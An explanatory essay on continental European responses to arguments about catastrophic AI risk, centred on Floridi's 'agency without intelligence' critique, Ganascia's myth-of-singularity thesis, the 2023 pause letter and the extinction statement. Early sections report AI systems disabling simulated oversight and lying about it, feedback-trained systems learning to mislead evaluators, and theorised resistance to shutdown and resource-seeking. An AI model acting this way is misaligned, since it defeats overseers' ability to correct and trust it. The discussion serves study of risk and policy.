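# How Continental European Thinkers and Governments Received Arguments About Catastrophic AI Risk

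## The argument for AI catastrophe and the Europeans who answered it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do mental work, such as translating, planning or proving theorems. Since about 2014, some philosophers and computer scientists, most of them writing in English, have argued that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Some of them mean a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of very large-scale harm that may fall short of extinction, while others mean an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The argument entered public debate in continental Europe in 2023, and the responses of Italian, French and German thinkers and officials have ranged from dismissal to full agreement.

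"Continental" is a loose label here. Luciano Floridi, the Italian philosopher who holds that AI acts without intelligence, spent much of his career at Oxford and now teaches at Yale, and several others in this debate also work in Britain or the United States. Defined by birth alone, the label would even include Nick Bostrom, the Swede whose book *Superintelligence* (2014), written at Oxford, set off the modern discussion.

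### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability at almost every cognitive task.
2. Greater ability does not guarantee good goals.
3. Many different goals give a capable machine reason to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
4. People may therefore lose control of such machines for good.

The oldest part of the argument is the idea that machines may surpass people. The British mathematician Irving John Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every person at every such activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers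 often call this the singularity, a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans lose control of events. Good opened the paper's abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he also worried about control, and Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes his condition that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

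The present argument requires only superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task, and holds even if this develops slowly, without an intelligence explosion. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answers those who rule out superintelligence with a story from physics. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the hope of atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust confident denials by experts, but it is not evidence that a particular breakthrough will come, and Russell did not present it as such.

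*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the "orthogonality thesis", and it is one of the paper's two main theses, both of which return in the 2014 book. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and deliberately leaves out anything richer, such as moral insight. A brilliant planner in this sense could care only about the number of sand grains on a beach. Even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and lack the faculty for grasping them. The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom accepts that people might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but says that one devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build.

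Researchers have since seen small-scale cases of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made a system better at convincing evaluators that its answers were right, without making them right more often. These results do not show that a far more capable system would have dangerous goals, but they do show that training can instil something other than what the trainers intended, and that the trainers may not notice until circumstances change.

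Bostrom's other thesis, "instrumental convergence", supplies the third step. A machine with almost any long-term goal is more likely to reach it if the machine still exists, keeps the same goal, and has more knowledge, technology and resources, so it has a reason to preserve itself even without a survival instinct. Even a modest goal does not obviously set a limit, since a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check its count. Humans could threaten such a machine and are made of matter it could use, so Bostrom concludes that it might cooperate with them only as long as cooperation served its goal. He concedes that the reasoning is weaker where expansion uses a lot of resources or where rivals of similar power could block it.

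Russell reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Engineers have always counted a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and people supply the objectives. If a machine more intelligent than its makers is given the wrong objective, it will achieve that objective at their expense. Russell's everyday example is the social media algorithm that maximises clicks. Users with extreme views are easier to predict, so an algorithm can raise its score by making users more extreme, though nobody asked for that. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. An article in Scientific American explains that such a machine has no reason to disable its off switch, because a person trying to switch it off is evidence that it is about to do something people do not want.

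The last step in the argument is from AI systems resisting control to people permanently losing it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require a system with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, though the instruction accounts for much of this behaviour. Experts disagree about what such findings imply for the future. Some consider human extinction plausible; others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even if people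 could never regain control, humanity might survive in a marginal position.

### Takeover, misuse and gradual loss of influence

The four steps describe a takeover by an AI. The term "catastrophic AI risk" also covers two other routes to catastrophe, and European critics often answer all three as if they were one.

In catastrophic misuse, a person or a state uses AI to build a biological weapon or to attack a country's infrastructure. This requires no misalignment, because the system does exactly what its user wants. Misuse can overlap with takeover, since someone could also order a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe machines should be free of it.

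The gradual version is newer, and part of it comes from Prague. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author works at Charles University, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI can do the work, that dependence ends. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that do not, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say. Voters might try to resist, but companies grown rich on AI could spend money to influence policy and public opinion. People might at first stay prosperous while losing influence, and later be unable to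 afford land and energy. All this could happen without any AI plotting against people, and making each AI system faithful to its designers would not be enough to prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while economies still needed many workers, people would keep much of their leverage.

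Official documents differ on which of these events "loss of control" covers, so two governments can sign the same statement with different events in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confines its discussion to "active" loss, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and treats over-reliance on AI separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the phrase for active loss, for control that people passively give up, and for slow shifts of economic and political influence towards machines.

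The difference also determines which objections apply. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024), a Finnish critique that draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, defines the "Existential Threat Argument" as the claim that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could lead to extinction if nobody controls it. This definition leaves out other existential risks from AI, as the paper acknowledges. It also leaves out the two middle steps, about goals and resources, which are supposed to explain why an intelligent machine would be dangerous. The paper replies in part that consciousness and intelligence are not properties of brain matter that engineers could copy. That may be an objection to the idea of a thinking machine, but it does little to address the risk that a terrorist will use a capable AI tool or that the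 economy will stop needing workers.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Most Europeans met the argument through two short texts from American non-profit organisations. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which is dated 22 March on its web page, although Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* says it was signed on 29 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. More than 1,000 people had signed when the first reports appeared, and the institute's count later passed 31,000.

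The letter mixed several worries. Its questions covered propaganda, the automation of jobs, and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its notes cited Bostrom and Russell alongside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

Within weeks, twelve Members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the Union's AI legislation answered the letter. They promised rules for "foundation models", large models that serve as a base for many applications, and asked Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI. TNW, a technology news site, quoted them as writing that progress had been "faster and more unpredictable" than expected. The lawmakers took the letter as a reason for urgency but refused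 its main request, a pause. One of the twelve, the Romanian Dragoș Tudorache, called that demand "unnecessarily alarmist", Fox News reported.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 names. The statement specifies no mechanism or policy, so a signatory could have had a takeover, a man-made plague or a slow decline in mind. This was partly deliberate, since the statement was kept brief to "open up discussion", according to a preamble quoted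 in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster DW.

TNW's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) highlighted the European signatories of the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, including Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. It also said that many of those raising the alarm were resisting regulation that could hurt their businesses. That September, von der Leyen quoted the statement to the European Parliament.

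### AI ethics and AI safety

The two texts also made public an academic quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics is the study of the harm AI systems do to people now, through discrimination, surveillance, opaque decisions or exploitative labour. On the Continent, much of this work belongs to digital ethics, the wider study of the moral questions that data, algorithms and digital technology raise in people's lives today. AI safety is research on preventing harm from increasingly capable systems, above all harm caused by misalignment and loss of control. The AI safety community is the mainly English-speaking network of researchers, funders and institutes that works on catastrophic AI risk.

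Several scholars whose work the pause letter cited rejected it. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they replied that the harms of AI "are real and present" and result from the acts of people and corporations. Margaret Mitchell, one of them, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Their objection concerns priorities and blame. It would stand even if the catastrophe argument were sound, since a true warning can still draw attention away from people already being harmed.

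*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers connect mostly within their own field and that the links between the fields are fragile. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, but this figure measures silence more than hostility, because a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score. Only 32 papers amounted to what they call radical confrontation, which was more common on the ethics side.

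Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that AI safety researchers and ethicists share worries about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They warn against caricatures that spread when the two groups don't talk to each other. One is that everyone in AI safety is committed to a strong form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Another is that ethicists deny what AI can do.

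AI safety research has since overtaken AI ethics research, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers six years of published research and reports that safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers it covers named Black or African-diaspora communities. The complaint that the letter provoked, about whose harms count, therefore still applies.

### Five European responses

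The positions in the table overlap, and some thinkers hold more than one of them.

| Response | A leading name |
|---|---|
| AI acts successfully without understanding anything, so fears of superintelligence are misplaced | Luciano Floridi, Italian philosopher |
| Machines are tools without minds, and responsibility stays with people | Julian Nida-Rümelin, German philosopher |
| Talk of extinction serves the technology companies and hides present harms | Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, French computer scientist and philosopher |
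| Technology must serve human dignity, and moral judgement must remain with people | Paolo Benanti, Italian Franciscan and adviser to the Vatican |
| The catastrophe argument is broadly sound | Leonard Dung, German philosopher |

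## Luciano Floridi and machines that act without intelligence

Luciano Floridi has argued since 2015 that fear of superintelligence rests on a mistake about how computers succeed. Commentators have often cast him as Bostrom's opposite, as Simeone notes in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (2022), a close reading of both men's work. He is a professor at Yale, where he founded the Digital Ethics Center, and at Bologna, according to ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi* (2026), an interview for a network of Italian scholars in North America. He also founded the philosophy of information, which treats information as the basic concept for understanding knowledge, ethics and technology. His view of AI grew out of that work and uses its vocabulary.

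### The infosphere and the fourth revolution

Floridi calls the whole environment of information the "infosphere". An Italian interview, *Il silenzio morale di Wittgenstein oggi è una colonna nel database*, gives his definition, which includes all informational entities and their properties, interactions, processes and relations. A bank record, a networked thermostat and the person who reads the thermostat all belong to it. In *Luciano Floridi* (2026), an interview for the Argentine newspaper Perfil, Fontevecchia recalls Floridi warning in the early years of the internet that it was more a new place to live than a new medium. Floridi uses the word "onlife" for the resulting condition, in which nobody can cleanly separate time online from time offline.

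His book *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) describes computing as the latest in a series of blows to human pride. Copernicus removed people from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the biological kingdom, Freud from the centre of the realm of reason, and Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, from the centre of the world of information. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), an article for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, Floridi gives two examples of this loss. People thought they were smart because they could play chess, but a phone can now beat a chess master. They also thought that buying what they liked made them free, but devices now predict what they will buy.

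The revolution is a change in how people see themselves, and it does not require machines with minds. When the BBC made a two-minute animation about the idea, Floridi complained that it had confused being better at tasks with being better at thinking.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi's central thesis is that machines now have agency, the capacity to act and complete tasks, without any intelligence, whereas for most of history doing a complicated job well required some understanding of it. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), he lists what machines lack, including intentions, consciousness and semantic skills, the ability to grasp what words and signs mean. They compensate with data and processing power. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won at the board game Go by using a database of about 30 million moves and playing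 thousands of games against itself. A later program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing itself, which Floridi compares to a pair of knives that can sharpen each other.

Floridi's favourite comparison is the dishwasher. A person and a dishwasher both produce clean dishes, but nobody concludes from this that the machine knows what a plate is.

The dishwasher also illustrates "enveloping", Floridi's term for reshaping surroundings so that a simple machine succeeds in them. Engineers built a closed box in which racks, hot water and a timer are enough, so they did not need a robot that could stand at a sink. The term comes from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space within which it can work. Floridi's Financial Times column, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (Floridi 2016), uses the example of car factories, where manufacturers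 build an artificial environment around the robots rather than sending them out into the world to build cars.

Suppose a retailer wants machines to fetch goods in a warehouse. In an ordinary storeroom, a machine would have to recognise a half-hidden box, get past a ladder, and work out what a colleague meant by "the blue ones at the back". The retailer can avoid these problems by changing the storeroom. Workers put a code on every item and shelf, fix a grid of markers to the floor, raise the shelves so that a low wheeled robot can fit underneath, and keep people off the grid. The robot then only has to read the marker below it, receive the number of the next free square from a central program, drive there and lift a shelf. It may outperform any human runner, but it has no notion of what a customer or a parcel is and would be useless in the shop next door. Its success depends on the understanding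 of the people who designed the layout.

Floridi thinks that societies have adapted the world to machines on a vast scale. While philosophers speculated about thinking machines, everyone else filled the world with sensors, applications and data, until it suited machines that understand nothing. His own concern is that people have to live in that world too. His interview with Fontevecchia is about what it means to stay human in a world that people redesign for machines.

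### The case against two churches

Floridi set out his case against the catastrophe argument in the 2015 article, the Financial Times column and the essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), and repeated most of it in 2022. He divides the debate over "true AI", meaning machines with minds like those in films, between two "churches", the "Singularitarians" who believe in it and the "AItheists" who don't.

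Floridi attributes three dogmas to the Singularitarians: that some form of superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that humanity will then run a major risk of being dominated by it, and that a primary duty of the present generation is to prevent its arrival or make sure it is benign. The 2022 version loosens the first dogma to "likely or at least not impossible", so many more people count as Singularitarians.

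He then answers four ways of defending these beliefs. One is to say that if a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but adds that humanity would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. Others say only that a superintelligence could develop. He accepts that the idea contains no contradiction, but sees an immense difference between "I could be sick tomorrow", from someone who already feels unwell, and "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being". In 2022 he added Bertrand Russell's example of a tiny china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody can disprove that it exists, but that is no reason to believe in it.

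Another defence starts from real problems, such as lost jobs and vulnerable digital systems, and moves on to machines with minds of their own. Floridi objects that nobody has explained how the ability to park a car would develop into a mind. He writes in the Financial Times that present technology is no more a step towards true AI than climbing to the top of a tree is a step towards the moon. The last defence appeals to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors in a computer doubles about every two years. Floridi answers with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds in 2014, so if that trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential often follows an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve and levels off.

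The AItheists make the opposite mistake. They reason that computers only manipulate symbols, that manipulating symbols is not thinking, and that AI therefore does not exist and cannot cause problems. Floridi accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion, because machines that understand nothing have still changed friendship, war, science and the reach of national law. His main example of an AItheist is the American philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Floridi's *The Fourth Revolution* together with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and mistook Floridi for a believer in true AI, a reading Floridi called "nonsense".

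His own position comes down to five claims.

1. A machine with a mind involves no contradiction, so it is logically possible.
2. Nobody knows how to begin building one, partly because people understand so little about the brain and human intelligence.
3. Present machines succeed through data and enveloping, so improving them does not lead towards a mind.
4. True AI is therefore "utterly implausible", and worry about superintelligence is laughable.
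5. The worry draws attention away from real evils such as famine, terrorism and environmental disaster, which makes it "irresponsibly distracting".

"H.A.L." in the title of the 2015 article stands for "Humanity At Large", which Floridi considers the real problem, rather than HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He writes in the Financial Times that people may misuse smart technologies to the detriment of "both the species and the planet". So he takes the danger of catastrophic misuse seriously and rejects only the idea of a takeover by machines.

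### Where the argument holds and where it does not

Floridi's religious labels prove nothing about superintelligence, because "dogma" and "faith" describe how people hold a belief, and a belief held dogmatically can still be true. He calls Singularitarianism irrefutable because it is a faith, yet he also asks its followers for evidence that computer science makes superintelligence remotely plausible, as if evidence could settle the matter. He accuses them of keeping their dates vague, but in 2022 he mocked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for naming a precise one, 2029.

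The labels also let him choose weak opponents. The believers he names in 2015 are Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, none of whom had published a worked-out argument. The 2022 restatement cites the books by Bostrom and Stuart Russell in a footnote and recommends a review that shows their limits. Floridi does not discuss the claims that a capable machine could have almost any goal and that most goals would give it reason to seek resources. He arguably does not need to, because he has already granted that a superintelligence would mean deep trouble, and his whole case depends on showing that none will come.

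Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only practical skill, whereas Floridi uses it to mean understanding. If a machine outperformed people at almost every cognitive task but understood nothing, Bostrom would call it a superintelligence. Floridi would class it with dishwashers, as a machine that performs tasks successfully without intelligence. He acknowledges in 2022 that the dispute is only about words if thinking just means doing more things better by processing more data. But in that case his arguments against true AI don't rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and whether agency alone can be dangerous is a separate question.

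Floridi's second claim, that nobody could begin to build true AI without knowing more about the brain, is hard to reconcile with the rest of his philosophy. He uses the dishwasher to argue that machines reach human results without copying human methods. If he is right, ignorance about the brain gives us good reason to doubt that engineers will build a humanlike mind, but little reason to expect machines to stay below human performance.

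The teapot comparison is stronger, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts something extraordinary. But nobody is spending money to put a teapot into orbit beyond Earth, while large companies are openly trying to build machines that match or surpass people. They may fail, but their efforts make the outcome more than a logical possibility. Floridi would reply that people with "abundant financial reasons" to call something possible are the last ones to ask. That is a fair reason to discount companies' promises, but less so warnings from researchers with nothing to sell.

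In 2022 Floridi recalled a colleague who argued that people should take the singularity seriously because flight had also once seemed impossible. He answered, rightly, that the same reasoning would support any prediction, including immortality. But the failed expert forecasts Floridi collected count against all confident predictions, including his own that true AI is "not going to happen." For example, Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be solved in two years. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996, and in 1997 he put his article in a food processor and drank it.

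Floridi's objection to extrapolated growth is half right. Nothing physical grows exponentially for ever, and, as the Financial Times column points out, Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence. But a sigmoid curve can have its ceiling at any height. On the standard version, the growth rate is r(1 − x/L), where x is the present level, L is the ceiling and r is the rate at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as on a true exponential, so it is hard to distinguish a low ceiling from a high one using early measurements. The limit on a turkey's growth is known because breeders know what a bird's legs and heart can bear. To rule out superintelligence, Floridi would need a reason to place the ceiling for machines at or below human ability, and the curve does not provide one. The catastrophe argument also does not depend on Moore's law, because it does not require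 fast progress.

Floridi's charge that worrying about superintelligence is an irresponsible distraction assumes that superintelligence is not a serious possibility. If it were, preparing for it would not be irresponsible. The charge also assumes that the worry takes attention away from other problems. Floridi documents such problems, quoting in 2022 a UNICEF and World Health Organization report that 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water, but he gives no evidence that worrying about superintelligence has this effect.

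Simeone reads Floridi more sympathetically. She borrows the term "slow violence" from the environmental scholar Rob Nixon, who uses it for harm that spreads gradually and out of sight, often among the poor. In her reading, Bostrom's scenario of a sudden takeover is a spectacle, and Floridi is trying to bring slower digital harms back into view. This explains his impatience well. She is less convincing when she suggests that mere logical possibility is enough for Bostrom, since the passage she quotes is a defence of estimating probabilities.

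### The replies of 2016

Within a week, *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (The Next Web, 2016) angrily answered the Financial Times column. It called Floridi a "Mickey Mouse" philosopher and appealed mainly to authority, citing the worries of Hawking, Musk, Gates and Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, who had helped to found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. When the writer asked Tallinn why he was worried, he answered, "I care about my children."

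Among the insults was one good objection, that Floridi had supported his claim of "no progress" with a single exchange from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. A judge had mentioned a car that would not fit into a parking space "because it was too small", and asked which was too small. The program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. The Next Web's writer pointed out that the exchange came from the 2014 contest, not the 2015 one as Floridi had written, and that the same program had scored 107 points out of 120 for relevance, correctness and clarity. One silly answer was thin evidence for calling the fears "scientifically unjustified", and today's language models answer such questions easily.

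The rest of the reply was weaker than Floridi's argument. The writer relied on the "unrelenting logic" of Moore's law, the same inference Floridi mocked with the turkeys. The writer also feared a "self-conscious machine", and so accepted Floridi's assumption that danger would require a mind. The complaint that Floridi never named AI's real challenges was fair criticism of a short newspaper column. In 2022 he named five: AI should be environmentally friendly, treat people as ends, share its economic gains, protect freedom and autonomy, and make people more human.

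The Financial Times also printed a letter from Jem Eskenazi under the headline "Humans can take any innovation and turn it into a weapon". The headline's claim is close to Floridi's conclusion that people are the problem.

### Enveloping and the open internet

In the Financial Times column, Floridi writes that his robot vacuum cleaner, a Roomba, will clean the floor better and better but "will never book a holiday for itself with my credit card". That is still true of the Roomba, but AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps for a user, can now search travel sites, compare prices and make bookings. They do this on websites that companies designed for people to use.

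Floridi could reply that an agent can book a holiday because airlines, hotels and banks have already turned timetables, rooms and money into data. On this view, the web is the largest envelope people have ever built. There is a good deal of truth in this, since agents still struggle with a guesthouse that keeps its bookings in a paper diary.

This defence stretches the concept of enveloping. In the warehouse, the retailer had to change the room before the robot could work, and the robot fails wherever the room is unchanged. On the web, an agent from 2026 can complete a booking on the same page where a program from 2016 fails. The surroundings are the same, so the difference must lie in the machine. Agents also cope with unfamiliar pages, badly labelled forms and instructions as vague as "somewhere warm, not too expensive". If a place counts as enveloped just because a machine succeeds there,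 the thesis can no longer be wrong and no longer explains anything.

A narrower version of Floridi's argument about enveloping still holds. Enveloping explains why machines succeed in factories and warehouses, and partly explains their success online, where everything is already in digital form. It also accounts for AlphaZero, since a board game with fixed rules is a perfect envelope. But it no longer sets a limit on where machines can work. If machines worked only in surroundings that people had prepared for them, people could keep them out of any area by leaving it unprepared. General agents weaken that reassurance, whether or not they understand anything.

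### From ChatGPT to autumn 2026

In 2015 Floridi promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. None did. In 2022 he called the Turing test a way to check whether AI was getting any closer to intelligence, and a very low bar that no AI had ever cleared. ChatGPT appeared later that year. In an essay for the magazine Letras Libres, Floridi (2023) wrote that large language models process text with extraordinary success, often producing work that nobody can distinguish from a human's, but that they do not reason or understand and are no step towards the AI of science fiction.

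This seems consistent, because he had always said that passing the test was necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. But if only failure counts as evidence, the test cannot show whether AI is getting closer to intelligence, which is what he had used it to show. Floridi's own examples have also changed, although he had accused the AItheists of making "what computers cannot do" a "conveniently movable target".

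He has since put more weight on the difference between syntax, the rules for combining symbols, and semantics, what the symbols mean. In a conversation with two Greek philosophers in Public Seminar (2025), he asks readers to imagine a jigsaw puzzle of a million pieces on a transparent screen. A person on one side watches Raphael's *School of Athens* appear and assumes that whoever is placing the pieces can see the picture. The machine on the other side has only white pieces. It matches their shapes through millions of steps, with no way to tell that the blue on the person's side is sky. He now says Searle is "absolutely right" that computers are syntactic engines. The story illustrates his thesis but does not prove it, because he assumes that the machine's pieces are white. Someone who thinks that training gives a language model some inner representation of the world would reject that assumption.

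An interviewer asked Floridi whether refusing to call AI intelligent showed a human or Western bias. He answered that intelligence has no single definition, and said he had counted more than twenty. He argued that the comparison between humans and AI should rest on something people in every culture share, the use of language to make sense of reality. His thesis is therefore about meaning and does not depend on a particular definition of intelligence. In 2015 he approved of Turing's remark that the question of whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which is hard to reconcile with his own firm answer that they cannot.

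In the same conversation, Floridi says he fears instead that a few companies hold both the data and the AI built from it, answer only to markets and face little competition. He expects a future closer to *Brave New World* than to *1984*, in which companies tell contented consumers what to eat, what to enjoy and whom to befriend. He also says that belief in AI's coming dominance could itself do harm if people stopped thinking critically. The future he describes resembles the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that companies gain the power that people lose. He looks to the European Union for resistance because it can plan years ahead, and complains that discussion of AI security is centred on the United States.

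Floridi compares the singularity to astrology and recommends joking about it rather than debating it, because an astrophysicist who debates an astrologer only lends the astrologer credibility. One joke he suggests is to point out how AI struggles with simple tasks, though this is risky because machines keep learning to do such tasks. His preference for jokes over debate also helps to explain why, after ten years, he has left the arguments of Bostrom and Russell largely unanswered.

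His Italian book *La differenza fondamentale* (2025) came out in Spanish as *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This Is Not Intelligence") (Floridi 2026). In September 2026 he told Fontevecchia that people should adopt AI intelligently and critically rather than try to slow it down. This view is far from the position of the 2023 pause letter.

By the end of the year, Floridi had become harsher about the motives of people who warn of an AI apocalypse. In 2015 he liked to believe that a "sincere sense of apocalyptic urgency" moved many Singularitarians, though he already suspected the influence of money in California. Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), the Portuguese version of an interview with the Spanish journalist Patricia Fernández de Lis, quotes him in its headline calling the theory the sum of misinformation, propaganda,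 interests and greed. This criticizes people's reasons for spreading the theory, and it could be true of many of them even if the theory is correct.

In New York in November, Floridi spoke of a "good fear" of AI as an extremely powerful tool, according to Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa”* (2026). In his view, the real fears concern data, the impact on the environment and who controls what. On the same day, Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale, Floridi a New York* (2026) quoted his complaint that the big technology companies had "sold too many promises". Floridi asks which people and companies control AI, while Bostrom and Russell ask whether anyone would control it.

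## French and German objections to the idea of a thinking machine

Floridi accepts that a machine with a mind is logically possible but argues that nobody knows how to build one. Several French and German writers object to the very idea of a thinking machine. Some say that forecasts of one rest on a law of progress that does not exist, others that only living beings think, or that no computation amounts to acting for a reason. Yann LeCun, the best-known French AI researcher, disagrees with them about what machines can become but dismisses the argument for catastrophic risk at least as firmly as they do.

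### Ganascia on Moore's law and the new Gnostics

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher at Sorbonne University in Paris, made the fullest French objection. Ganascia (2017) asks in the subtitle of *Le mythe de la Singularité* whether people should fear artificial intelligence. He answers that the singularity is a myth in the strict sense, a story that takes the place of an argument.

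He begins with Moore's law, which describes what chipmakers achieved over several decades. No theory explains why that progress should continue, he argues, and miniaturisation has to stop somewhere because transistors are made of atoms. Even if computing speed kept doubling forever, computers would only run the same programs faster. Nobody can therefore use the trend to predict when the singularity will arrive. He also finds the attempt odd because extrapolation assumes that the future will resemble the past, while the singularity is supposed to be the moment when it stops doing so.

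Like Floridi's joke about the turkeys, this objection works well against Ray Kurzweil, who does predict dates by extrapolating trends, but less well against the claim that superintelligence may come at some point. Chips improved between 1975 and 2015 even though no law of nature guaranteed that they would.

Ganascia also distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without anyone steering it, while philosophers call a being autonomous if it sets its own rules and chooses its own ends. Machine learning produces autonomy only in the engineer's sense, because people select the data and define the score that the program is trained to raise. Ganascia concludes that a machine will not develop a will of its own and turn against its makers. But Stuart Russell's warning concerns a machine that keeps the objective it was given and pursues it at people's expense.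 Such a machine is dangerous partly because it lacks autonomy in the philosopher's sense.

The other half of Ganascia's case is about religion. The publisher's description of *Le mythe de la singularité* calls the movement a "nouveau millénarisme", a new version of the old belief that the present age is about to give way to another. Ganascia himself compares believers in the singularity to the Gnostics of the first centuries AD, who thought that a lesser god had botched the material world and that the spirit could escape it through knowledge. Believers in the singularity also find nature defective, hope to free the mind from the body by copying it onto a computer, and expect a break that divides history in two. Ganascia calls this a "pseudomorphosis", a term from mineralogy for a mineral that has replaced another and kept its outward shape, because he thinks the singularity is a much older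 faith in the form of science.

Like Floridi's talk of churches, the comparison may explain why people believe on thin evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The French philosopher Kammerer even embraces the resemblance, arguing in *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique* that a future entity could be so knowledgeable, powerful and durable that it would play a role close to that of a god, and could even resurrect the dead. Critics who find this absurd still have to show which step of the argument fails.

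The comparison also fits only some of Ganascia's targets. The publisher's description names Nick Bostrom among them and treats the threat to humanity and the promise of a "transhumanity" as parts of the same view. The promise does resemble a doctrine of salvation. But there is no salvation in Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal concerns grains of sand, and the four steps of the catastrophe argument don't involve uploaded minds or immortality.

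### Markus Gabriel's first view

Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, became famous for arguing that the world, understood as a single totality, does not exist. Lüber (2026) explains in *Does the world even exist?* that Gabriel thinks things exist in many separate "fields of sense", so a unicorn exists in mythology but not in zoology.

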